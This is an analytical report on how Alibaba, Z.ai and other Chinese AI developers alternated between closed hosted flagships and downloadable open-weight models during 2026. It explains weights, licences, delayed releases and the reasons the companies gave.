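# How open Chinese AI developers kept their models after Alibaba closed its flagships in April 2026

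## What it means for a model to be open, and what was reported in April 2026

People usually call an AI model open if anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and closed, or proprietary, if the developer keeps it on its own servers and charges customers for sending it requests. Since early 2025, many of the best-known open models have come from China.

Around 2 April 2026 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, released three models that people could use only through its own services. Alibaba had published its models for download for years, so reporters saw this as a change of course. Later releases by Chinese companies were mixed. Z.ai, a developer in Beijing, released a closed variant that spring, then made its next top model available for download within weeks. In August Alibaba unveiled its largest and most capable model to date, according to Gulf Times'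 *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026), and made it available for download.

Seven companies come into the comparison:

- Alibaba, in Hangzhou, makes the Qwen family of models, mostly through its cloud-computing arm, Alibaba Cloud.
- Z.ai, which used to trade as Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language models and a video generator.
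- DeepSeek, also in Hangzhou, is the creation of Liang Wenfeng, who made a fortune in hedge funds.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it.
- ByteDance, best known abroad for TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the Seedance video generator.
- Kuaishou runs a short-video app that competes with ByteDance's, and makes the Kling video generator.

Chinese companies' current enthusiasm for publishing models dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to the best American model of its type, and DeepSeek let anyone download it and use it commercially. Other Chinese companies hurried out releases of their own. *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* (Ding, 2025) covered one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3 series of April 2025. *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts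 in open-source AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reported that by August Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, was boasting of "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing". That meant publishing models of every size, and for every medium from text to video. Eight months later, in April 2026, Alibaba was releasing models that were not open.

### Weights, services and licences

A language model consists of a fairly short program that sets the order of the calculations and a huge list of numbers, called weights, that those calculations use. The developer starts with random weights, shows the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of words, the weights hold what the model has learned. Oman Observer's *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* calls them "underlying learned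 settings". The program is often public and reveals little. Nearly all the cost of development goes into the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

Being able to download a model doesn't guarantee being able to run it. The version of Qwen3.5 that Alibaba published in February 2026 has 397 billion parameters (another name for the weights), according to Benzinga's *Alibaba Challenges US Dominance With Qwen 3.5 Launch* (2026). At two bytes per number, a common format, that makes a file of almost 800 gigabytes, more than any single AI chip can hold. A small company would have to rent a serious server. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba published that April, has 35 billion parameters, or 70 gigabytes, and with coarser rounding the file shrinks to under 20. A good desktop computer can manage that. (The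 "A3B" in the name means that only about 3 billion of the parameters take part in each step. This makes the model quick, but its owner still has to store all 35 billion.)

Someone with a copy of the weights can keep confidential data in-house, train the model further on their own material, and go on using it if the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt. The developer can't recall the weights, and it can stop rivals from running them and selling access only if the licence forbids that. Such competition matters a good deal to a company like Alibaba, which has a large business running models for customers, known as Model as a Service.

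Customers use a closed model through an API, a paid connection that sends requests from their software to a model on someone else's servers. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus works this way. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* (2026) gives a price of as little as 2 yuan ($0.29) per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, a software firm that sent the model 50 million tokens a month would pay about $15, plus a charge for the answers. The model also works with other companies' programming assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Code, so a programmer might hardly notice where it is running. At these prices, plenty of customers have no practical reason to want the weights. But Alibaba sets the price, chooses when to change or retire the model, and decides who may have an account.

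Developers attach a licence to the weights they publish, and the terms vary widely. Permissive licences, most commonly MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost anything, including selling products built on the model. Non-commercial licences allow free use only for non-business purposes, so a company has to ask the developer first. Revenue-threshold licences are free for most users but set extra conditions, such as signing a separate agreement, for certain businesses above a stated revenue. Nothing in the weights file enforces the licence, so a hobbyist may well ignore terms that a bank with a legal department will follow.

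### Why open weights are not the same as open source

"Open source" is an older term from software. Strictly, it describes work that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. An open-weight model can fail to meet that standard because of its licence, for example if the licence bans commercial use.

A model can also miss the standard because its developer has kept back the materials used to build it. With ordinary software, programmers can read and edit the source code and rebuild the program from it. Weights don't allow this. A user can adjust them by further training, but can't tell from them what text the model learned from or how the developer obtained it, and can't repeat the training. Alibaba had published Qwen3 models for anyone to download, but Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from a Stanford University research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure,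 gave the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired its training data. The assessors found a Qwen3 technical report that mentioned 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and listed broad types of content, such as books and code.

People disagree about how much the missing training data matters. It makes little practical difference to a company that only wants to build a product, which needs just a permissive licence and a working model file. But a researcher would want the data to check whether the model has seen the answers to a test, and a publisher who suspects that the model learned from pirated books would want to look for them.

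The press mostly ignores the distinction between open source and open weights. The Star's *Alibaba releases record-setting next-generation Qwen3 model to cut costs by 90%* (2025) said that the open-source approach "makes the source code of AI models available", but most of what Alibaba had uploaded was weights. When a news story from this period calls a Chinese model open source, readers can safely assume only that people could download the weights, and they need to check the licence separately.

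### Four questions about openness

Even with the vocabulary straight, "is this company open?" is a bad question, because people asking it may want to know any of four things:

1. Can anyone download the weights?
2. What does the licence permit?
3. How long after launch do the weights appear?
4. Which model in the developer's range do they belong to?

An invented company, Heron, shows how answers about openness can differ. On 1 March Heron launches two models. It publishes the weights of Heron Small the same day, under Apache 2.0, but offers Heron Large, which is much better, only through its API. On 29 March it publishes the weights of Heron Large as well, under a licence that forbids business use without Heron's written agreement.

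Heron kept its best model, Heron Large, closed on 1 March and released it for download four weeks later, on 29 March. A student with access to university servers can now run it for free. A bank can download the same file but must ask Heron's permission before using it, and Heron may refuse or charge a fee. The bank can use Heron Small however it likes without asking, and has been able to since 1 March. Heron's openness therefore depends on the model, the date and the user, so a table that sorted companies into "open" and "closed" could put Heron in either column.

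Early reports are least reliable about timing. On launch day, outsiders can't tell whether a model's weights will come out a month later or never, unless the developer has announced its plans. Even a month's delay matters when new models arrive quickly. Alibaba launched Qwen3.5 on 16 February 2026 and Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April, 45 days later. At that pace, a customer who waits four weeks for the weights misses more than half of the model's time as Alibaba's newest.

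In this report, a "flagship" is the most capable model that a developer offers at a given time. Companies use the term more broadly. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026) applies it to the whole Qwen series and also to a phone app. Flagships are also soon matched by newer models. In September 2025, as The Star reported, Alibaba published a model that it said could run on consumer-grade hardware and matched its flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was less than five months old. So a developer that publishes only its smaller models may still be giving away something about as good as its top model from a few months earlier. That is enough for many users, but some need the best model now, and developers get them to pay by not publishing it.

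Alibaba released the weights of some Qwen3.6 models but not others. DeepLearning.AI, an education company that publishes a weekly AI newsletter, reported in *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* that Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus private and made those of the less capable Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B freely available.

Reports of the same launch can leave different impressions of whether anyone can download a model's weights, which looks like the simplest of the four questions. Verdict's *Alibaba launches Qwen 3.5* described one model in two forms, one to download and one hosted on Alibaba's cloud. Benzinga gave the hosted version's product name, Qwen-3.5-Plus, and called it closed-source. The two accounts don't conflict, but someone counting closed Alibaba models from the headlines could count one in February or none.

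### The reports of 2 April 2026

The comparison began with a Bloomberg report on Thursday 2 April that Alibaba had released its "third proprietary AI model in as many days". OODA Loop also ran the story, under the headline *Alibaba Unveils Third Closed-Source AI Model in Focus on Profit*. The newest model was Qwen3.6-Plus, which Alibaba aimed at programming and other multi-step tasks. The other two were an upgraded image generator and a model that takes in speech and images as well as text. Bloomberg's reporter, Luz Ding, wrote that this departed from the usual practice of many Chinese developers, such as MiniMax and DeepSeek, which "prefer to open up their models to promote usage and adoption". According to Ding, the motive was money, because a proprietary model lets Alibaba keep more control and charge more users directly. Ding also noted that Alibaba had promised to keep releasing open-source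 models and was going proprietary "in select instances", an important qualification that the headline omits.

Other coverage supports the basic facts. Caixin's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) gives the same launch date. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days* also counts it as the third, and reports that customers use the model through Alibaba's API. DeepLearning.AI still listed Qwen3.6-Plus as closed after Alibaba had moved on to Qwen3.7-Max, so the release of its weights was not just delayed by a few weeks.

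Benzinga, an American service that writes short items for stock-market investors, described MiniMax and DeepSeek in similar terms the same day. This can't be treated as a second, independent observation, because Benzinga's items on Alibaba lean on other outlets' reporting. It credited the *South China Morning Post* in its February piece on Qwen3.5, and the technology site Pandaily in its 31 March item on the speech-and-image model, which survives as Webull's *What's Going On With Alibaba Stock Tuesday?* Bloomberg is the most likely source of the 2 April comparison, though similar wording on the same day doesn't prove it.

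The whole contrast between Alibaba and its rivals therefore rests on one sentence in one news story, and that sentence is less precise than it looks. It describes what companies typically do, without naming a particular model or licence. MiniMax let people download its weights that spring but required businesses to get permission for commercial use, so it is an odd example of open licensing. The sentence also leaves out ByteDance and Kuaishou, which both kept their video generators proprietary. Compared with those two, Alibaba's behaviour would have looked normal.

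Alibaba was already selling a closed model, Qwen3.5-Plus, in February, but it released a large downloadable model alongside it. By 2 April it had launched Qwen3.6-Plus with nothing of comparable size to download. The medium-sized Qwen3.6-35B-A3B followed two weeks later, if the date in GMT8 Press' *Alibaba (09988) launches open-source Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B model* is right. Alibaba also kept its new speech-and-image model closed, although, according to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, it had openly released the previous generation. The change was narrower than abandoning open models, but it affected the models that Alibaba had most reason to charge for.

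### Releases from February to April 2026

- 16 February: Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3.5 and offers Qwen3.5-Plus as a hosted service. The date is that of the news story on the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba Cloud* topic page.
- 31 March: Alibaba launches Qwen3.5-Omni, the speech-and-image model, as a closed model (CnTechPost's date).
- Between 31 March and 2 April: Alibaba upgrades its image generator, also closed.
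- 2 April: Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, closed.
- 16 April: Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (GMT8 Press's date).
- April: DeepSeek and Moonshot each publish the weights of their flagship models.
- During the spring: Z.ai sells a closed variant and, within weeks, publishes the weights of its next flagship. MiniMax publishes weights under a licence that makes commercial use subject to its permission.

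## Alibaba: closed flagships and open smaller models

For most of 2025 and 2026, Alibaba sold access to its best Qwen model and gave smaller ones away. The free models attract programmers, some of whom later become cloud customers. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* similarly argues that smaller open models help Chinese developers find customers abroad but won't cover the cost of giant data centres.

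Alibaba applied this strategy more strictly in April 2026, dropped it for one model in August, and went back to it in November.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-Omni | Published |
| 16 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Published |
| 24 February and 2 March | Seven smaller Qwen3.5 models | Published |
| 30 or 31 March | Qwen3.5-Omni | Closed |
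| 1 April | Wan2.7-Image | Closed |
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Published |
| Late April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | Published |
| May | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max | Published on 12 or 13 August, without image input |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | Published |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| 4 December (date of report) | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Published |

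### Closed Max models began in 2025

Qwen's top tier, Max, dates from January 2025, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. For a year and a half, Alibaba offered Max models only through its API and chat app. So the vice-president who boasted of "full-scale" open-sourcing in August 2025 was exaggerating, since Alibaba had already been holding back its top tier for months.

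A month after the boast, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* introduced the next Max model, which had more than 1 trillion parameters and was the Qwen team's largest yet. The post pointed readers to the API and the chat app. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, from the same newsletter, reported that Alibaba did publish two other new models that month under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Qwen3-VL accepts images and video as well as text, and Qwen3-Omni also accepts sound and can reply in speech.

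People who couldn't download Qwen3-Max were missing very little. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score of AI model tests run by the independent company Artificial Analysis, it ranked just behind Qwen3-235B-A22B, an older Qwen model that anyone could download and that was less than a quarter of the size. This may be why few people complained in 2025 that Alibaba was turning away from openness.

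### What changed in spring 2026

Alibaba released eight Qwen3.5 models in two weeks in early 2026. The 397-billion-parameter model came first, followed by three smaller versions on 24 February and four more on 2 March, according to the Qwen team's release log on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The smallest had 0.8 billion parameters, few enough to fit on a phone.

The three closed models came next. A machine-written digest attached to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) dates Qwen3.5-Omni to 30 March, a day before the date CnTechPost gave, and the image generator, Wan2.7-Image, to 1 April.

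According to the Qwen team's log, the open models Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B came out on 16 and 22 April, so users waited 14 days after Qwen3.6-Plus for a free Qwen3.6 model and 20 days for a second. Between those two releases, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, a closed early version of the next Max model. Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, was also closed. Around then Alibaba also began charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

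After 22 April the log has no entries for 16 weeks, and it lists no Qwen3.7 model of any size. For one generation, then, Alibaba seems to have kept the paid half of its strategy and skipped the free half. (The log covers only the main language models, so Alibaba may have published other kinds in the meantime.)

By April 2026, Alibaba had kept its top model closed for over a year. That month it extended the practice further down its range. Qwen3.6-Plus, unlike Qwen3.5-Plus, had no downloadable equivalent. The largest downloadable model shrank from 397 billion parameters in the Qwen3.5 generation to 35 billion in the next, a drop of more than 90%.

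Judging the loss by model size exaggerates it, because small models were improving quickly. The Qwen team titled its post about the 27-billion-parameter model "Flagship-Level Coding in a 27B Dense Model" ("dense" means that every parameter is used at every step). The title is advertising and covers only programming, but it suggests that Alibaba wasn't trying to make its free models unattractive.

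### The reasons Alibaba gave

In its press release of 2 April, Alibaba Cloud promised to support open-source developers with "selected Qwen3.6 models in developer-friendly sizes". It kept the promise within three weeks. The release gave no reason for withholding the larger model.

Alibaba did give a reason for closing Omni. Alibaba Cloud said the models were relatively unpopular with developers, citing download figures from Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish weights. The *South China Morning Post* reported this, according to a summary by Hwang, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday.

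Alibaba's claim of low demand may well be true, despite its Omni models' high rankings on Hugging Face. Qwen2.5-Omni led the site's model rankings in April 2025, according to TechNode (2025). In September 2025 Jiang, also in the *South China Morning Post* (which Alibaba owns), reported that Qwen3-Omni had reached the top of the site's trending list. But a trending list measures current attention, so a model can top it for a week after launch and still get few downloads over a year. Even if the claim is true, low demand is a weak explanation for withholding the models, because uploading a finished model takes little work compared with training one. It also can't explain why Alibaba withheld Qwen3.6-Plus, which belonged to its most popular line.

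Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, gave a different explanation on X. Zheng wrote that building a flagship with state-of-the-art performance was always the top priority, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly important or urgent. This would explain why Qwen3.6-Plus came before the small models, but not why Alibaba closed the flagship. The post was also one employee's account, written two weeks before Alibaba released a small model.

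Neither explanation mentions money. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* inferred from the pattern of releases and the turnover in Qwen's leadership that Alibaba wanted its best models to produce revenue. That inference is reasonable and has some direct support. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in March that selling access to models would become a key driver of the cloud business. But Wu was describing a business plan, and a company can sell access to a model whose weights it has also published, as Alibaba did in February.

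### The reorganisation and the departure of Lin Junyang

Much of the speculation about motive came from events inside the company. Lin Junyang, the technical leader of Qwen, announced on X on 4 March that he was "stepping down", without saying why. Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) reported that Yu Bowen resigned the same day. Yu ran post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Hui Binyuan, a researcher who specialised in programming, had left in January.

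Wu accepted Lin's resignation the next day. In a memo to staff, he wrote that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy, spend more on research, and form a group of executives to find resources for the model teams, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, would run Tongyi Lab, the unit that makes Qwen. Less than four weeks later Alibaba launched the first of its three closed models. The memo wasn't false, since Alibaba went on publishing smaller open models, but it didn't mean that nothing would change.

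The restructuring went on through March and April:

- On 16 March Wu set up Alibaba Token Hub, which merged five units, including Tongyi Lab and the business that sells access to models. (AI companies bill by the token, hence the name.)
- By 8 April Alibaba had formed an AI technology committee with Wu at its head, as Caixin (2026) reported. Li Feifei replaced Zhou as the cloud arm's chief technology officer, and Zhou stayed in charge of the Tongyi unit.

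Caixin reported that Alibaba created Token Hub to fix two problems that had little to do with openness. Computing power was scattered among separate teams, and only about half of it was in use during the Lunar New Year holiday. Qwen3.5 had also fallen behind smaller Chinese companies' models at programming, just as demand for AI agents was growing quickly. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, and they use far more tokens than chatbots do. A company could fix both problems without closing any models, but the merger put the people who train Qwen in the same unit as the people who sell it.

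The claim that Lin left over a dispute about open source comes mainly from the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, published that April. Citing two people with knowledge of the matter and a staff memo, the newspaper reported that disagreements over strategy had led senior Qwen figures to leave. Lin had been a leading advocate of open models. The newspaper reported that senior managers had put Lin under growing pressure over the resources used to train them, particularly after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models that beat Qwen at programming. One person familiar with Alibaba's strategy called Lin's team "too focused on benchmark rankings and open source", neither of which helped the cloud business. The same person said Alibaba would keep publishing advanced open models in some areas. Alibaba declined to comment.

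This is the best evidence that revenue motivated the change. It deserves some weight because the sources claimed inside knowledge and the prediction about further open models came true. But the harshest judgement of Lin came from one anonymous person who also praised Lin's successor, so it may be the winning side's version of events.

Another dispute, over how to organise the Qwen team, could by itself explain Lin's departure, whatever Alibaba did about licences. Alibaba planned to split the team into several independent units, which would have left Lin managing much less. According to Caixin's digest, Lin wanted the people who do initial training and post-training to work as one team. CnTechPost reported that executives admitted they had communicated the planned split badly. It did connect the personnel changes with an effort to work out how open releases affected API sales, but it named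 no source for that.

According to Caixin, Lin had reported to Zhou since 2022, which covers the years when Qwen made its name with open models. Zhou was therefore not an outsider, though the *Financial Times* described Zhou as a business veteran whom Alibaba had brought in to lead the change. The Hangzhou government's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026) described Zhou as continuing to lead the lab, while CnTechPost reported that Zhou was taking over temporarily. Lin's departure cannot explain why Alibaba first closed its top tier, since it released Qwen3-Max as a closed model while Lin was still in charge.

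### Alibaba publishes its largest model in August 2026

In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of a Max-class model "for the first time", as the Qwen team wrote on GitHub. Alibaba (2026) launched the model, Qwen3.8-Max, on 3 August with 2.4 trillion parameters and said in the same announcement that the weights would follow the next week. The Qwen team's log dates the release of the weights to 12 August. *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) gave 13 August, probably because of the time difference.

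The model became available to download nine or ten days after launch, and customers knew about the delay from the start. Businesses that wanted to run the model themselves could plan for it, unlike anyone waiting for Qwen3.6-Plus in April.

Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 47 for Qwen3.7-Max, and ranked fifth among all models, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Only one open model scored higher, Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 60.

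But Alibaba didn't publish everything it was selling. The API version of Qwen3.8-Max reads images and video, and accepts up to a million tokens at once, or several long novels. The downloadable version handles only text and has a shorter limit. vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide to running the model with vLLM software, confirms that the published files have no vision component. Alibaba also attached a custom licence with extra conditions for large businesses. The model is about 4.8 terabytes, six times the size of Qwen3.5, so most users would get it from a company that hosts it. They would benefit from competition between hosts on price and privacy terms.

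Two days later, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B with all its features under the standard Apache 2.0 license. This was the more useful release for somebody with one good computer.

Alibaba didn't explain the change. Its announcement of 3 August mentioned the coming weights in half a sentence and otherwise described what the model could do. In *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, a story in the state-run *Global Times*, Zhang (2026) quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua on possible reasons. Ma argued that restrictions on advanced chips had pushed Chinese companies towards efficient models that customers can run themselves, and that a company gains more in the long run from having developers build on its models than from API sales alone. Both points may be right, but they were equally true in April, when Alibaba was closing models.

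Competition fits the timing better. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai alternated in having the best open model. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai days after Moonshot had made Kimi K3 available, and released the weights at the same time as the official version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out. With rivals giving away models better than Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba had less to gain from keeping its own closed. Nobody at Alibaba has confirmed this explanation, though, and the company's next flagship suggests that it is incomplete.

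### Qwen4-Max is closed again

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and released it generally on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The new model also has 2.4 trillion parameters, but this time Alibaba did not release the weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that the company would make smaller versions available soon.

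Park (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a detailed post on a Korean programmers' forum, found no mention in the Qwen team's launch text of releasing the Max weights, then or later. On 17 November, Park also found no Qwen4 models on Qwen's Hugging Face page. Alibaba could still publish the weights, but in August it had announced a weight release on launch day, so its silence in November probably meant that it had no plans for one.

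When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without open weights, it returned to its practice since January 2025 of keeping its Max models closed. Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model that had ever been open. The Next Web therefore got the history almost backwards when it summarised its story, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), with the line "unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed". The launch would have looked like a sudden retreat to a reader who had started following Qwen in August.

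If pressure from open rivals explains Alibaba's decision in August, it should have mattered in November too, when Moonshot was still ahead on some tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, Stan scored Kimi K3.1 at 67.2 and Qwen4-Max at 48.5. Alibaba still closed Qwen4-Max. It may have judged that opening Qwen3.8-Max had cost it too many API sales, or it may have been concerned about security, since Stan reported that Alibaba had removed training data that would improve the model's hacking skills. Alibaba hasn't given either reason.

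Alibaba's prices don't suggest that it closed models in order to charge more. Per million input tokens, it charged $2.50 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max, $2.00 for Qwen3.8-Max and $1.50 for the closed Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba released its smaller models on roughly the same schedule as in spring. On 4 December, 18 days after the launch of Qwen4-Max, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported that Alibaba had published a 35-billion-parameter Qwen4 model under Apache 2.0. In April, the wait for the equivalent Qwen3.6 model was 14 days. The new model accepts images, video and more than a million tokens of context, and in those respects it offers more than the much larger model Alibaba gave away in August.

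### Is a developer closed if its second-best model is free?

Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it had published more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026. Most of them were old or small, so the total matters little to a customer who needs the best model today. A better measure of Alibaba's openness is how much worse its best free model is than its best paid one, and how long the free model takes to catch up.

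Alibaba wasn't very closed by that test. In September 2025 the free model was marginally ahead on the Intelligence Index. In August 2026 Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, 5 points above Qwen3.7-Max, the flagship Alibaba had been selling since May. Someone who refused to pay in May could run a higher-scoring model on their own machine for free three months later. One index can't cover everything people use models for, and the free model was slow to reach its answers, but a user who could wait three months probably didn't lose much.

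Alibaba was more closed in April than in February for users who can't wait for the weights of its flagship models. A company that sells a programming assistant loses customers if a competitor's assistant is better this month. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside server can't use a closed model, so it is limited to the best one it can download. Until the weights come out, rival hosting companies can't offer these models and researchers can't look inside them.

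By late April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus were both closed, so its open models ranked third in its range at best.

The description fits much better from November onward. Alibaba's best model is now Qwen4-Max, which is closed. The next best is probably Qwen3.8-Max, whose text-only version is already on other people's servers and can't be withdrawn. Anyone selling Qwen4-Max has to persuade customers to pay for it when they could get its predecessor from another host. Alibaba's main argument so far is that Qwen4-Max costs less to use. In its own test of office work, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max.

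## Z.ai: a closed variant first, open weights later

Two weeks before Alibaba's run of closed launches, Z.ai released a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo. Z.ai was known for downloadable models, so the release raised the question of whether it was starting to keep its best models closed. VentureBeat, an American technology news site, saw a possible shift towards the American pattern, in which companies attract developers with open models and make their money from proprietary ones.

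GLM-5-Turbo was a closed side product, and Z.ai hadn't closed its frontier model. It published the weights of its next two flagships under the permissive MIT licence, in April and June. But it sold access to one of them, GLM-5.1, for 11 days before releasing the weights, and it has done the same with later models.

### GLM-5 and its closed variant

Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026 (12 February according to its own release notes, *New Released*) and put the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. The model has 744 billion parameters, and according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* it immediately ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis. By mid-March, at least five hosts were selling access to GLM-5 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts.

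Z.ai was the only host on OpenRouter for GLM-5-Turbo, which it began rolling out on 15 March. The company had tuned the model for agents that use tools and work through long chains of steps. VentureBeat compared Turbo with GLM-5 using OpenRouter's live data. Turbo finished a response in about 8.2 seconds, while GLM-5 took between 9.3 and 11.2, depending on the host. Turbo failed in 0.67% of its tool calls, against 2.33% to 6.41% for GLM-5. A lower failure rate helps in long jobs, where one failed step can spoil the rest. But the variation among GLM-5's hosts shows that performance depends on the host as well as the model. Because only Z.ai ran Turbo, nobody outside the company could tell how much of the advantage came from the weights.

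Z.ai didn't charge much more for Turbo than for GLM-5. In March OpenRouter listed Turbo at $0.96 per million input tokens, slightly less than GLM-5. By April Z.ai's list price for Turbo was $1.20, compared with $1.00 for GLM-5.

Z.ai described Turbo as "currently" closed-source and said that its capabilities and findings would go into the company's next open model. VentureBeat pointed out that Z.ai had not promised to release Turbo itself. Outsiders also couldn't tell from the open model's weights whether Z.ai had kept its promise. GLM-5.1 was good at the long agent tasks that Turbo was built for, which is consistent with the promise, but Z.ai could have achieved this without using Turbo's findings.

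Z.ai seems never to have published Turbo's weights. VentureBeat still described the model as proprietary on 7 April. By June, Z.ai's model collections on Hugging Face included one for GLM-5.1 but none for Turbo, and the company had last updated its *GLM-5* collection on 11 February, a month before Turbo came out. Z.ai could have uploaded the weights elsewhere without announcing it, but it had little reason to do so once it had better models to give away.

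When Turbo launched, Z.ai's flagship was still GLM-5, which anyone could download, sell access to or train further. Turbo was therefore not evidence that Z.ai had closed its flagship.

### GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2

GLM-5.1 is a better example of a closed flagship, although it was closed only briefly. Build Fast with AI's *GLM-5.1 Review* (2026), dated 28 March, reported that Z.ai had launched the model the day before and that everyone on its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, could already use it. WhyOps, a technology blog, reported at the time that Z.ai had confirmed it would release the weights under the same licence as GLM-5's but had not yet given a date.

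Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence on 7 April, 11 days after the hosted launch. A later post from Build Fast with AI gives the same two dates. Neither site is a strong source, but VentureBeat confirms the date of the weights. Z.ai's release notes list GLM-5.1 only under 7 April, so anyone relying on them would conclude there was no delay.

With GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced the model and released its weights on the same day. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a guide from a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, dates both to 16 June. Z.ai again used the MIT licence, and advertised the model as having "no regional limits". Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) repeated the point, telling readers that they could download the model and use it commercially anywhere.

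The open release of GLM-5.2 is the strongest evidence against the idea that Z.ai was moving away from open models, because a company that wanted to keep its best work for paying customers would have kept this model closed. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. That put it first among open models and third among all models then available, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55. Z.ai charged the same API price for it as for GLM-5.1.

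### What counts as a delayed release

In a delayed release, a developer sells access to a model first and publishes its weights days or weeks later. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 this way, but it apparently never published the weights of GLM-5-Turbo, only those of related models before and after it, so customers who built a product around Turbo never got a version they could run themselves.

In late March, Z.ai had promised to release GLM-5.1's weights but had given no date, which made the model harder to classify than one with a scheduled release. Subscribers couldn't tell whether to expect the weights in a week or in the autumn, and Z.ai could have changed its mind without missing a deadline. GLM-5.1 became a delayed release only when Z.ai released the weights.

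The main commercial benefit of delaying the weights is a short monopoly for the developer. Customers could choose among hosts of GLM-5 by speed and price, but for its first 11 days GLM-5.1 was available only from Z.ai. With a model this large, the delay mostly postpones competition from other hosting companies, because few people would run it at home. In its article on GLM-5, Hugging Face estimated that running the model took at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, even with the weights in a compact format, and called it "an API model for 99% of users".

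A delay also gives the developer time to find faults while it can still fix them. Five days before GLM-5 officially launched, OpenRouter offered it free and anonymously as "Pony Alpha". It handled more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, giving Z.ai a large test with real users before it published anything. In August, Z.ai used the delay with GLM-5.3 to have outside security partners run safety checks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

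Until the weights are released, users go without the ordinary benefits of having them. WhyOps also complained that GLM-5.1 subscribers were limited to 100,000 tokens of context, about half of what the model accepted when Z.ai published it. Outsiders have to study the model through a service that the developer controls. When the weights of GLM-5.1 came out, a Z.ai leader known as Lou wrote on X that the open-source community could now verify "with their own hands" the model's ability to work for long periods.

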